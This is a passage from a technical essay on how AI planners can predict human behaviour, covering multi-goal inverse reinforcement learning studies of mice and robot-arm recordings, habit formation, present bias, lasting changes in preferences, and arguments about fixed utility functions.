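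A planner that assigns everyone the same goal can match this average by setting the value of a safe crossing at about 7.9, although nobody on the street values it at that. For a single crossing by a stranger, it predicts as well as a planner with two goals. The two planners' forecasts differ when a delivery robot travels along the street and sees the same person at one crossing after another.

| Forecast | One goal | Two goals |
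|---|---|---|
| She crosses at the first crossing | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| She crosses at both of the first two | 15% | 27% |
| She crosses at the second, having crossed at the first | 38.5% | 70% |
| She crosses at the second, having waited at the first | 38.5% | 19% |

The one-goal model treats each choice as independent, so it gives two crossings in a row a probability of 0.385², or 15%. The two-goal model gives 27%, the average of 0.73² for a person in a hurry and 0.04² for a stroller. A single crossing raises the probability that she is in a hurry from 50% to 95%, so the forecast for the next crossing rises to 70%. Changing beta cannot reproduce this, because the one-goal model's forecast would still not depend on what she had just done.

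The average also fails when conditions change. If everyone came to believe that the chance of yielding was 0.9, the one-goal model with its value of 7.9 would predict that more than 99% of people cross. Only about 92% would actually cross (83% of the strollers and nearly all the others), leaving about 8% waiting at the kerb.

Suppose that the robot has watched someone cross three times in a row and she then stops hurrying, perhaps because she has missed her bus. If the robot assumes that goals never change, she has to wait at seven crossings before its belief that she is in a hurry falls below one half. If it allows a 10% chance that her goal changes between one crossing and the next, two waits are enough. Allowing even a small chance of change keeps the robot from becoming too certain, but slightly weakens its forecasts while her goal stays the same.

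### A decision process with a hidden goal

Researchers formalise this by adding a hidden variable to the Markov decision process. It records which of a small number of goals (also called "intentions" or "modes") the person has at each step. Each goal has its own reward function and therefore its own action values, and the person follows the noisy-rational model using the action values of her current goal. An observer sees only the states and actions, and must infer from them what the goals are, which one was active at each step, and what makes the person switch goals.

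Most of these models calculate action values by adding up future rewards as if the person's present goal would last forever. The modelled person therefore never prepares for a goal she will have later. For example, these models fail to predict that people will pack a sandwich for a long walk before they are hungry.

Methods for this problem differ mainly in how they let the goal change. Four of them were tested on the same set of recordings, which Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. Mice ran freely in the dark for seven hours through a labyrinth with 127 junctions and dead ends. Ten of the mice were thirsty, and a port at one dead end gave them water at most once every 90 seconds. The mice also went home and explored, so water was not their only goal.

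### Smooth drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let goals fade in and out. Their method, DIRL, represents the reward of each place as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps":

r_t(s) = Σ α_k(t) × u_k(s)

Here u_k(s) is the reward of place s on map k, and α_k(t) is the weight of that map at time t. Each weight follows a random walk, so it equals its previous value plus a small random change. The program starts from random maps and weights, then alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed.

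Two maps were enough for the thirsty mice. One had nearly all its reward at the water port and the other at the entrance, which was the mouse's home. The weight on water was high when a mouse entered and then fell, and after about six seconds home was worth more. For a second group of mice, which were not thirsty and had no water port, DIRL inferred a home map and a map that favoured leaving home and spreading out through the maze. DIRL predicted held-out runs far better than two standard methods with a fixed reward function.

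But it estimates one set of weights for all the runs, as a function of the seconds since each run began. It therefore needs more than a hundred similar runs, which Ashwood and colleagues had to select with a clustering program. Sharing the weights also makes the smooth curves hard to interpret. If each mouse gave up on water abruptly, some at four seconds and others at eight, the shared weight would still decline gradually.

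### A memoryless chain

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume instead that goals switch abruptly. In their method, HIQL, a table gives the probability of switching from each goal to every other goal at each step. This is a Markov chain, so the chance of a switch depends only on the current goal. Under this assumption, a mouse that has been searching for water for ten minutes is as likely to give up in the next second as one that has just begun.

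With two goals, HIQL's labels for the thirsty mice's behaviour made sense. Under one goal, the mice took the best route to the water port. Under the other, they went to the entrance and stayed there. They switched from the first goal to the second more often than the reverse. HIQL also predicted held-out runs better than DIRL, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that goals change in steps rather than smoothly.

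The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. In a simulation where an artificial agent changed its goal abruptly, HIQL beat DIRL even when both had only one goal and so could not represent the switch. Some of HIQL's advantage must therefore come from solving for rewards more accurately. In the labyrinth, however, adding goals improved HIQL's predictions much more than DIRL's, which a better solver alone would not explain.

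Zhu and colleagues also applied HIQL to mice choosing between two water spouts, only one of which worked at a time. Once a mouse had reliably chosen the working spout for a while, the researchers moved the water to the other one. The program divided the choices into three "intentions". Under the first, mice returned to a spout that had just given water and left one that had not, and they chose correctly 86% of the time. Under the second, they also returned after getting water but chose at random after getting none, and were correct 64% of the time. Under the third, they tended to alternate between the spouts, and were correct 56% of the time.

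These are probably not different goals, since the mice presumably wanted water throughout. A reward function fitted to each stretch of behaviour can describe a change of strategy as easily as a change of goal. Some neuroscientists avoid the question by using models in which the decision rule switches, without assigning it a reward. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes such models, which researchers have applied to mice and courting flies. A planner may only need to represent a switch in strategy to predict the next choice. The difference between a new strategy and a new goal matters when the surroundings change, because a thirsty mouse with a new strategy will still go wherever the water is.

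### A short memory

A mouse that has just drunk has a reason to do something else, but a memoryless chain does not account for this. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, add two kinds of dependence on the past. In their method, SWIRL, the chance of switching goals depends on the animal's location as well as its current goal. The reward can also depend on the last two places the animal visited instead of only the present one.

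The first test of SWIRL used an artificial agent that alternated between home and water in a five-by-five grid. The agent earned a reward for arriving at the water and for leaving it, but not for staying. Only the full version of SWIRL recovered the rewards accurately. Versions without access to the agent's previous location failed to recover the water reward, and versions in which goal switches did not depend on location were worse at identifying when the agent had changed goals.

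Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to 238 recordings from the labyrinth, each 500 steps long, whereas earlier methods had used runs of about 20 steps. It found three goals, which they call water, home and explore. While the mouse was exploring, the reward for the water port depended on where it had been. On a scale from 0 to 1, arriving from elsewhere was worth 0.7, staying at the port 0.4 and leaving it 1.0. This fits the apparatus, because a mouse that had just drunk could get no more water for 90 seconds.

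Recording more than the last two places soon requires a large table. With 127 places, there are 16,129 possible pairs and about two million triples. Most of these never occur, because a mouse can only move to a neighbouring place, but the table still grows with each extra place recorded. A record of the last two places also cannot show whether 90 seconds have passed since the last drink, or how tired the mouse is.

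### A learned memory

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the table with a recurrent neural network. This is a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary forward. Their method, PRISM, leaves it to the network to learn what to remember. At each step i the network outputs a weight f(i, k) for each goal k, based on what it has read so far. PRISM combines this with how well each goal explains the action that the animal took:

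w(i, k) = f(i, k) × π_k(a_i | s_i) / Σ f(i, j) × π_j(a_i | s_i)

The sum runs over all goals j, π_k is the noisy-rational policy for goal k, and w(i, k) is the "responsibility" of goal k for step i, meaning the probability that goal k was active at that step.

Suppose a pedestrian jogs up to the kerb on the busy street, and the network therefore gives a weight of 0.8 to her being in a hurry. If she then waits, the hurried goal scores 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.216 and the strolling goal scores 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.192, so the probability that she is in a hurry falls to 53%. If she crosses, it rises to about 99%.

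PRISM does not know the goals in advance, so it has to learn the reward functions and the network together. It alternates between them:

1. Start with arbitrary reward functions and an untrained network.
2. Use the formula to calculate how responsible each goal is for each recorded step.
3. Train the network to predict these responsibilities from the history. An optional penalty discourages it from changing its output too quickly.
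4. For each goal, run inverse reinforcement learning on all the recordings, counting each step in proportion to that goal's responsibility for it.
5. Return to step 2 and continue until the results settle.

A goal that starts out slightly better at explaining trips to the water port will receive more responsibility for those trips. Its next reward function will then value the port more and explain the trips even better. HIQL also alternates between assigning responsibility and updating reward functions, but it has to pass forwards and backwards through each recording because every goal depends on the one before. PRISM can treat each step separately once the network has summarised the history. The labyrinth took about 140 rounds and five minutes on a laptop.

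### What PRISM predicted

Sheng and colleagues began with an artificial agent that simulates frustration. It crosses a small grid towards a far corner and counts its collisions with a barrier. The chance that it gives up and heads for its starting point is 15% after one collision and rises by 15 percentage points with each further collision, up to 90%. The count returns to zero when the agent switches goals. The recordings don't include the count, so a model can track it only by remembering the collisions.

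PRISM predicted the agent's held-out actions best, and HIQL did almost as well. A second measure was how far the policy recovered for each goal fell short of the true policy, where 0 would be perfect.

| Method | Reaching the corner | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two goals | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL, two goals | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| The same reward solver with one goal | 2.06 | 6.74 |

Sheng and colleagues describe PRISM as the best for both goals, but the single-goal model did better on the corner. The single-goal model seems to have learned the agent's main goal well but missed the other. PRISM's lead over HIQL is small, given that the test was built around something HIQL cannot represent.

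On the mouse recordings, PRISM found the same three goals as SWIRL and fitted the held-out data better. Its log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL and −0.87 for a model with one goal. These figures appear to be average natural logarithms per move. If so, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL and 42% for the one-goal model. Random guessing among the four possible moves would give 25%.

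These figures may overstate how well PRISM predicts behaviour, because the network's input at each step included the action the mouse was taking at that step. The network could therefore favour whichever goal made that action likely, whereas a planner predicting a mouse or a pedestrian does not yet know the action. This could also help explain why PRISM's score kept improving as the researchers added goals, reaching −0.52 with six. The gap between three goals and one is large, and SWIRL found a similar pattern with a different method, so the case for several goals is stronger than the case for PRISM's kind of memory.

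The last test used BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people moving objects with remote-controlled robot arms. PRISM needs a limited number of states and actions, so the researchers sorted the camera images into 2,048 groups and the arm movements into 32. With four goals, PRISM divided the recordings into stretches of approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments. The boundaries were sharp and were consistent across different objects and rooms, although nobody had labelled the recordings.

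People made the decisions here, so the method is closer to the pedestrian case. But the person operating the arm may have had only one goal, such as putting a spoon in a bowl. Someone with a fixed reward for that goal would also grasp the spoon and then carry it. A planner can still use the division to predict the next movement, as long as it doesn't treat the gripper closing as a change of goal.

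### Costs that change within one movement

What people try to minimise can also vary within a single movement. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of 15 people who sat in front of a vertical bar and reached out to touch it. Every person made 20 movements from each of five starting arm postures. The recordings came from an earlier study by Berret and colleagues, who had explained the movements using fixed weights on quantities to minimise, such as energy and jerky motion.

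Mehrdad and colleagues modelled reaching movements as minimising a weighted mix of seven quantities, with weights that changed from moment to moment. Joint acceleration dominated, especially at the start and end of the reach. Sudden changes in torque, the turning force at a joint, had a smaller weight that rose in the middle. One set of changing weights, learned from 75 of the 1,500 movements, worked for all 15 people and all five postures.

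Mehrdad and colleagues report that this shared cost function reduced the average error in the predicted joint angles by about 27%, from 15.4 degrees with the fixed weights to 11.2. However, their results for the five postures average about 12.5 degrees, which would be a reduction of about 20%. The overall figure matches one they report for another version of the model, so it may be a copying error. The benefit also varied by posture, as the error fell from 16.2 to 7.8 degrees for one but by less than one degree for another.

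The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the weights change, because the new method also learned from joint speeds and the older weights came from a different procedure. A cost function with new weights every two samples also has far more freedom to fit the data. Still, it is encouraging that the same pattern worked for everyone, because a robot handing a tool to a stranger would not have to learn that person's cost function first. Functions fitted to each person and posture did better, though, with an average error of 9.6 degrees.

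All of these people kept the same goal, touching the bar, from beginning to end. The study shows a regular change in how they traded off the quantities they were trying to minimise as they moved. This is easier to predict than a change of goal, because it follows from how far the movement has progressed.

### From a labyrinth to a street

Anyone using these methods to plan on a street would have to decide how many goals people have. Researchers can compare different numbers on held-out data or use a statistical score that penalises extra parameters, but they usually make the final choice themselves. For the mice with two spouts, the score supported either two or three goals, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because the result was easier to interpret. For the robot arms, PRISM's fit improved with each added goal up to six, the largest number tried. Sheng and colleagues used four in their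 analysis because additional goals split the recordings into fragments too short to name.

Most of the methods also need a model of the environment that gives the probability of each next state. This is easy to supply for a mouse in a labyrinth, where turning left leads to the left-hand corridor, but harder at a crossing, where the next state depends on what the drivers do. HIQL has a version that learns without such a model, and Sheng and colleagues propose the same extension for PRISM. Continuous movement is another obstacle. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) presents a method that can describe freely moving mice, but it can recover the rewards behind their behaviour only when the states are discrete. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also points out that rewards are harder to identify from behaviour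 when they can vary over time.

PRISM works on complete recordings, but a car has to detect a change of goal as it happens. Sheng and colleagues tried a version that could in principle run live. It fitted the data about as well, but its reward functions were harder to interpret.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns people interacting with other people. A mouse that turns away from the water in the labyrinth has probably changed its goal, but a pedestrian who steps out at a crossing may be in a hurry or may be a stroller who trusts this particular driver. A stroller who values a safe crossing at 4 and puts the chance that the driver will yield at 0.875 has an expected utility of 1, the same as the person in a hurry who puts it at 0.7, and both cross 73% of the time.

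A planner cannot distinguish the person in a hurry from the stroller by that choice, but the two would respond differently if the driver accelerated. If both then lowered their estimate to 0.6, the person in a hurry would still cross about 12% of the time and the stroller less than 1%. A program that allowed for several goals but assumed everyone had the same expectations would mistake the stroller's confidence for hurry and overestimate how often she steps in front of an accelerating car.

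## Habits, impatience and lasting changes in what people want

A pedestrian who is late for a bus hurries only until she catches it. A planner that deals with the same people for months, such as a delivery robot on a regular route, also has to predict behaviour that such temporary goals don't explain. People keep doing things after they no longer have a reason to, drop plans when the time comes to carry them out, and sometimes come to want different things.

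### How a habit differs from a choice

Suppose the pedestrian crosses the road every morning to buy coffee at a kiosk. A safe crossing is worth 4 to her and she thinks a driver will yield with probability 0.9, so with beta = 1 she crosses 83% of the time. Then the kiosk closes for good, and she knows it. A safe crossing is now worth nothing to her, so the expected utility of crossing is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−20) = −2, and the forecast falls to 12%. But if crossing there has become a habit, she may step off the kerb as often as before. Recordings from before the closure would not show which forecast was right.

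Psychologists define a habit as behaviour triggered automatically by cues that a person has learned to associate with it. The cue may be a place, a time of day, other people or a mood. Most habits begin with a goal. People at first connect a situation with an action and its reward (Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues, 2023, supplementary materials). After enough repetition in the same setting, the situation can prompt the action whether or not they still want the reward. This saves mental effort, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) note in *The evaluation of devaluation*, but it makes behaviour less flexible.

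### Lowering the value of the reward

The standard test for a habit is to make the reward less attractive and see whether the action continues. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the typical experiment with rodents:

1. Train the animals to press a lever for food, some for a moderate time and others for much longer.
2. Put half of each group off the food, either by letting them eat their fill of it or by teaching them an aversion to it. Do the same to the other half with a different food.
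3. Return the animals to the lever and count how often they press it, without delivering any food.

Experimenters withhold food in the last step because an animal that tasted it again could learn to stop pressing. After moderate training, animals that no longer want the food press less than those that still want it, so they must have been pressing to get it. After extensive training, the two groups press about equally often.

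Researchers disagree about whether extensive training has the same effect on people. *A Sequential Sampling Approach* describes the result as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans. Buyalskaya and colleagues are more sceptical. They discuss an experiment in which participants learned that two abstract images led to different snacks. After long training, participants kept choosing the image for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. Later experiments, with food and with tokens worth money, did not reliably reproduce this result.

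Buyalskaya and colleagues find a study of popcorn eating more convincing. Cinema-goers with a strong habit of eating popcorn kept eating it when it was stale, but they ate less stale popcorn when they watched a film in a meeting room or had to eat with their non-dominant hand. People with weaker habits ate less of the stale popcorn even in the cinema. The habit therefore depended on familiar surroundings and a familiar way of eating.

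Vázquez-Millán and colleagues warn that such tests can indicate habits where there are none. If the researchers do not reduce the value of the reward enough, people may continue because they still want it. For example, the pedestrian might still cross after the kiosk closes because there is a bakery next door. Other experiments use response times to detect habits. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* describes a task in which participants trade cookies for diamonds over four days of training. The sign of a habit is a slower response after the diamonds' values change, even if the choice is correct. A planner that only has to predict someone's choice could ignore such a habit, but a car might have to allow for the delay.

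### Gym visits and handwashing

Buyalskaya and her colleagues studied habits outside the laboratory using electronic records in *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023). They started with over 12 million check-ins by 60,277 regular users of a North American gym chain, and over 40 million occasions on which 5,246 hospital workers could have washed their hands. According to Caltech's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*, they tracked more than 30,000 gymgoers and more than 3,000 hospital workers.

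The researchers fitted a separate model to each person to estimate the probability of a gym visit or a handwash from features of the situation, such as the day of the week. The model dropped features that did not help the prediction. The researchers set aside about 15% of each person's record to test the predictions. They tracked how predictable each person became and counted a habit as formed when predictability levelled off. This took about six months on average for going to the gym and a few weeks for handwashing.

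For 76% of gymgoers, a longer gap since the last visit made another visit less likely. For 69%, a run of visits on the same day of the week made a visit on that day more likely. Every hospital worker studied was more likely to wash their hands after a shift in which they had washed often, and 77% were less likely to wash when entering a room than when leaving it. About two-thirds were more likely to wash in rooms where their colleagues did so more often. They may have been responding to an empirical expectation, or those rooms may have had better-placed sinks.

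Predictability is an imperfect measure of habit. Someone who deliberately plans to train every Monday and Thursday is also predictable, and the records can't be used to tell whether anyone acted automatically. The researchers left out people who went to the gym on more than 90% of days or washed at more than 80% of opportunities, because the method works poorly when behaviour hardly varies. This may have excluded some of the strongest habits.

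The researchers found that more predictable gymgoers responded less to a programme that encouraged attendance, and described this as consistent with the experiments on devalued rewards. But the programme made going to the gym more rewarding instead of less, and people who already go often have less room to increase their visits. The supplementary materials also report that tests with realistic changes in reward found no evidence that people had become insensitive to them. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that routines form at different speeds than it does that people stop caring about the results.

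Earlier estimates of how long habits take to form relied on questionnaires. In the best-known study, by Phillippa Lally and colleagues, 82 people were asked every day for 84 days to rate how automatic a new behaviour felt. The median time to form a habit was 66 days, with a range of 18 to 254. Times longer than 84 days are extrapolations from a curve that fitted well for only 39 people.

Later research suggests why a gym habit takes longer to form than a handwashing habit. In *Habits, Quick and Easy*, participants rated exercise the most complex of 25 behaviours and handwashing among the simplest. Behaviours also tended to be more automatic when people did them often and in stable surroundings. A systematic review, *Time to Form a Habit*, reports that habits are stronger when people choose them for themselves. Katy Milkman, one of the researchers on the gym study, told Knowledge at Wharton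 that complexity, frequency and the type of reward probably matter more than any fixed number of days.

A planner may not need to estimate habit strength in ordinary conditions. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* used toothbrushing records from two trials to test a model that calculated habit strength. The model predicted the next day's brushing no better than simple summaries of past brushing did. If it has an advantage, it should appear when the reward or the surroundings change, as in the closed-kiosk example.

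### Plans that people make and then reverse

About 70% of smokers say they want to quit, but fewer than one in ten succeed each year, according to Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021) in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*. Habit is one explanation. Another is that the pleasure of a cigarette is immediate, while most of the benefit of refusing it comes later.

Economists call an especially strong preference for immediate rewards present bias, and usually describe it with the beta-delta model, which David Laibson popularised in 1997:

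U = u₀ + β × (δ × u₁ + δ² × u₂ + δ³ × u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the utility a person gets today, u₁ the utility she gets tomorrow, and so on. The discount factor δ makes each further day count for less, as γ does in the Markov decision process. The extra factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of all utility after today. When β = 1, the formula gives ordinary discounting. This β is unrelated to the beta of the noisy-rational model.

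Suppose a woman considers on Sunday whether to sign up for a gym class on Monday. The effort of the class has a value of −6 on Monday, and its benefit has a value of 10 on Tuesday. Not going has a value of 0. Let β = 0.5 and, for simplicity, δ = 1.

- On Sunday, the class is worth 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 10 = 2, so she signs up.
- On Monday, it is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so she stays at home.

Her tastes have not changed. On both days she values the effort at −6 and the benefit at 10, and β and δ are the same. On Sunday, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so the formula halves both. By Monday the effort is immediate, so the formula halves only the benefit.

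Ordinary discounting cannot produce this reversal. With β = 1 and δ = 0.9, the class is worth 0.9 × (−6) + 0.81 × 10 = 2.7 on Sunday and −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3 on Monday. Waiting a day divides the whole sum by 0.9, so a positive value stays positive.

A planner that ignores present bias can therefore mispredict her behaviour. If it observes only that she stays at home, it might set the benefit at 5, which also makes the class worth −1. With a noisy-rational beta of 1, it would correctly predict that she attends 27% of the time, but it would predict the same rate for signing up in advance, when the true figure is 88%. A planner that observed only her sign-ups would wrongly predict that she attends.

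People who know that they are present-biased may try to limit their later choices. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman designed a method for inferring such people's preferences. In their example, a woman walking to a vegetarian restaurant takes the short route and goes into a doughnut shop on the way, unless she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. A robot sharing the pavement with her could mistake the detour for random behaviour.

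Cigarette purchases suggest similar foresight. The economic theory of rational addiction assumes that smokers know smoking today will make them want to smoke more tomorrow, and plan accordingly. Such smokers should buy in bulk to save money, then ration themselves. Buyalskaya and colleagues point out that people often buy small quantities instead, despite generous discounts for larger ones. A smoker who expects to give in to temptation has a reason to keep fewer cigarettes at home.

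Present bias changes more decisions when it is stronger. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, especially between experiments with money and those with other rewards. A β of 0.5 is well below the typical estimate. With β = 0.9, the woman would still reverse her plan, but only if the disutility of the effort were between 9 and 10, so present bias of that size mainly affects close decisions.

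### Four ways of coming to want something else

If the woman instead stops signing up for classes altogether, the change may be lasting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen.

**Learning what one wants.** She may have found out that she dislikes group exercise, a preference she had from the start without knowing it. If so, a planner should expect her to try different things at first and then settle, sooner if she gets good information. Discovering facts can have a similar effect, since someone who learns that a class does nothing for her health has less reason to attend.

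**Drift.** The pedestrian's tastes may shift gradually for no particular reason. If the value she puts on something changes each month by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total change after 25 months has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √25 = 1. A change of 1 in the value she puts on a safe crossing would move the forecast from 83% to 67% or 92%. The planner cannot predict the direction, but it can widen its forecast as its recordings get older.

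People sometimes set out to change what they value. Someone who wants to appreciate opera, for example, may keep going to performances before she enjoys them. A noisy-rational model would classify her first dull evenings as errors and predict that she will stop going. To predict that she will continue, a planner has to account for the change she is trying to make.

**Transformative experience.** The philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) introduced the idea of experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. She argues that people cannot make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and comparing how much they would value it, because they cannot know beforehand what parenthood will be like for them. An AI planner has an easier task because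 it can use records of how other people's behaviour changed after they had children, without knowing what parenthood is like. These records will predict averages better than any one parent's new priorities.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat learning differently from drift, deliberate change and transformation. If a person learns what she likes, her later preferences are better informed than her earlier ones. After the other three kinds of change, her new preferences may not be more rational in any sense. This matters most to an assistant that has to decide whether to serve her earlier or later preferences. For prediction, the main difference is that information can speed up learning but will not necessarily affect the other kinds of change.

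Sometimes a person's choices change while their preferences stay the same. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, give the example of someone who prefers to eat dessert after the main course. She turns down cake at seven, before the main course, and accepts it at eight, after she has eaten it. A planner can represent this preference with a reward that depends on the sequence of events instead of only the present state.

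### How stable measured preferences are

Most research on whether preferences last for years concerns general attitudes, such as willingness to take risks or to wait for a larger reward. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures of attitudes to risk from 579,114 people. People's descriptions of their willingness to take risks, and their reports of how often they took them, were more stable than their choices in behavioural tasks such as gambles. Stability also varied with age and with the kind of risk, and the measures agreed poorly with one another.

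Patience seems fairly stable too. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015), Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger spent two years offering about 1,400 people choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. The overall pattern of choices stayed the same, and individuals' choices were correlated from year to year. Some people's choices still changed considerably, but these changes were unrelated to changes in their circumstances.

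Low stability in such data may reflect measurement error rather than changed preferences. Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.6 with itself after a week, when hardly anyone's preferences could have changed, and 0.45 after five years. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 is then measurement error. Dividing 0.45 by 0.6 gives 0.75 as a rough estimate of how strongly the underlying preferences are correlated over the five years. Measurement error may partly explain the low stability of gambles, since people often find them unfamiliar and answer inconsistently.

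Poor agreement between measures is harder for a planner to deal with. If someone's answers about investments are a poor guide to how she behaves in traffic, it doesn't help that those answers are stable over time. These studies also measure broad attitudes, which could stay the same while a person gives up the gym, moves house and starts walking to work.

### Learning from someone who is still learning

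A program that recommends films may have to predict the choices of a viewer who does not yet know what she likes. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would treat her early experiments as evidence of settled tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically how much an observer can infer in such cases. The viewer learns how much she enjoys each film she picks, but the observer sees only her picks. Her true reward function, meaning how much she would enjoy each film, stays fixed while she learns.

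The answer depends on how she learns. If she is a "no-regret" learner, her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, where regret is the enjoyment she would have had by always choosing her best option minus the enjoyment she actually had. An observer can then identify her favourite by assuming it is whatever she picked last. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the total loss from following this guess is at most 1 more than the upper limit on her own regret.

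However, the observer cannot learn how much she likes anything else. Someone who watches only thrillers may dislike every other genre or enjoy them all equally, and she has no regret in either case. If the thrillers disappeared from the catalogue, the observer could not predict what she would watch next.

An observer can learn more if she is noisily rational and her estimates of how much she likes each option approach the truth. She then picks other genres from time to time, and how often she does so shows how much she likes them. The observer calculates the share p(a) of her choices that went to each option and, up to a constant, sets

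R(a) = (1/beta) × (log p(a) − the average of log p over all options)

Suppose that with beta = 1 she would pick thrillers 80% of the time once she knew her own tastes, and comedies and documentaries 10% each. A thriller is then worth log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 more to her than a film from either other genre. If she spends her first 30 films trying the genres equally, her first 100 will include about 66 thrillers, 17 comedies and 17 documentaries. The observer will estimate the difference at log(66/17) = 1.36, because it mistakes her experiments for indifference between genres. After 1,000 films the estimate will rise to about 1.99.

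Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks in this way if the viewer learns quickly enough. The guarantee is weakest for options she rarely picks, and the observer has to know beta. The work consists of proofs, with no data from real people, who may not be noisily rational even after they have learned. The proofs also cover only one of the four kinds of lasting change. If her tastes drifted towards comedy after 1,000 films, the method would still count every thriller she had ever watched.

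### Telling the cases apart

Each explanation predicts something that the others do not, although a planner may need months of observations or a well-timed question to find it.

| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Noise | Departures from the forecast go in both directions and do not build up over time |
| Habit | The action continues after the reward has gone but weakens in new surroundings |
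| Present bias | The person signs up in advance, drops out on the day and signs up again |
| Learning | Early experiments give way to steady choices, sooner if she has good information |
| Drift | Choices a year apart differ more than choices a week apart, with no event to explain it |
| Deliberate change | She seeks out something repeatedly before she enjoys it |
| Transformative experience | Many of her choices change together after one event and do not change back |

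The gym example shows how to separate present bias from noise and from a loss of interest. If noise were the only reason for missing classes, people would sign up about as often as they attended, but in the example they sign up 88% of the time and attend 27% of the time. Asking a woman who has just skipped a class whether she wants to sign up for next week's would help show whether she has lost interest. If she is present-biased, she will probably sign up again, but if she has lost interest in exercise, she will decline.

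Outside an experiment, several things often change at once. Buyalskaya and colleagues mention that turnout fell substantially when Los Angeles County merged its voting precincts, even after allowing for extra postal votes. Some people may have voted out of habit and lost the cue of a familiar polling place. But many had further to travel, and a model with a fixed utility function would predict lower turnout for that reason alone. To separate the effects of habit and distance, researchers would need voters whose polling place moved but was no harder to reach.

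## Whether a fixed utility function can imitate norms and changing goals

Defenders of fixed utility functions can explain most of the cases so far, just as longer journeys could explain the lower turnout in Los Angeles County. An apparent norm, habit or new taste may be a response to a burden or an opportunity that the modeller left out. Their case rests on three premises that are more or less true but don't let a planner predict what people will do next. The premises are that some utility function fits any behaviour, that a plausible one can explain apparent changes of taste, and that a utility function can represent a norm as a loss of utility for breaking it.

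### A utility function for any behaviour

The first premise is the mathematical fact that a fixed utility function can fit any behaviour. The function depends on a person's history, meaning everything she has seen and done so far. It gives an action a utility of 1 if she would in fact take it after that history, and 0 otherwise. Whatever she does therefore maximises the function. If she crosses on red on Mondays and waits on Tuesdays, the function gives a utility of 1 to crossing on Mondays and to waiting on Tuesdays. The function never changes, because it already contains every change in her behaviour.

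AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states that any history of behaviour is consistent with maximising utility, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. The page credits this argument to Rohin Shah.

A similar construction works for people who act partly at random. The noisy-rational model with beta = 1 reproduces their behaviour if the reward for each action is the natural logarithm of its probability and the person considers only the present step. A pedestrian who crosses on red 20% of the time gets a reward of log 0.2 = −1.61 for crossing and log 0.8 = −0.22 for waiting. Crossing is therefore worth 1.39 less than waiting, which is almost the same difference as in the earlier calculation with a norm, although this function contains no norm.

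### Stable tastes and changing stocks

A utility function that simply rewards hopping on Wednesdays does not explain why someone hops on Wednesdays. The best-known defence of fixed tastes, Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), is much more demanding. It proposes that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar in everyone. When behaviour changes, they should look for a change in incomes or prices, including implicit prices that are not listed in any shop.

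The theory assumes that people don't want goods for their own sake. They use goods, time and skill to produce what they want, such as the enjoyment of music:

U = U(M, Z)

M = M(t, S)

Here M is the enjoyment of music, Z is everything else, t is the time spent listening and S is a stock of musical skill built up by past listening. U never changes. An experienced listener gets more enjoyment from an hour of music than a beginner does, so each unit of enjoyment takes her less time. Economists call what she gives up for each unit its shadow price. As this price falls, she consumes more enjoyment, and an observer might conclude that she has come to love music. On this account, the woman who keeps going to the opera before she enjoys it is investing in a skill.

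Using heroin, by contrast, reduces the stock, so the same dose later produces less euphoria and the shadow price of euphoria rises. If the user's demand for euphoria hardly responds to its price, she takes more heroin while getting less euphoria from it. Stigler and Becker inferred that a tax on a harmfully addictive good would reduce addicts' use only slightly, whereas a tax on a good like music would reduce its use a lot. This prediction can be tested against data on purchases, unlike the function that rewards hopping, which no data could contradict.

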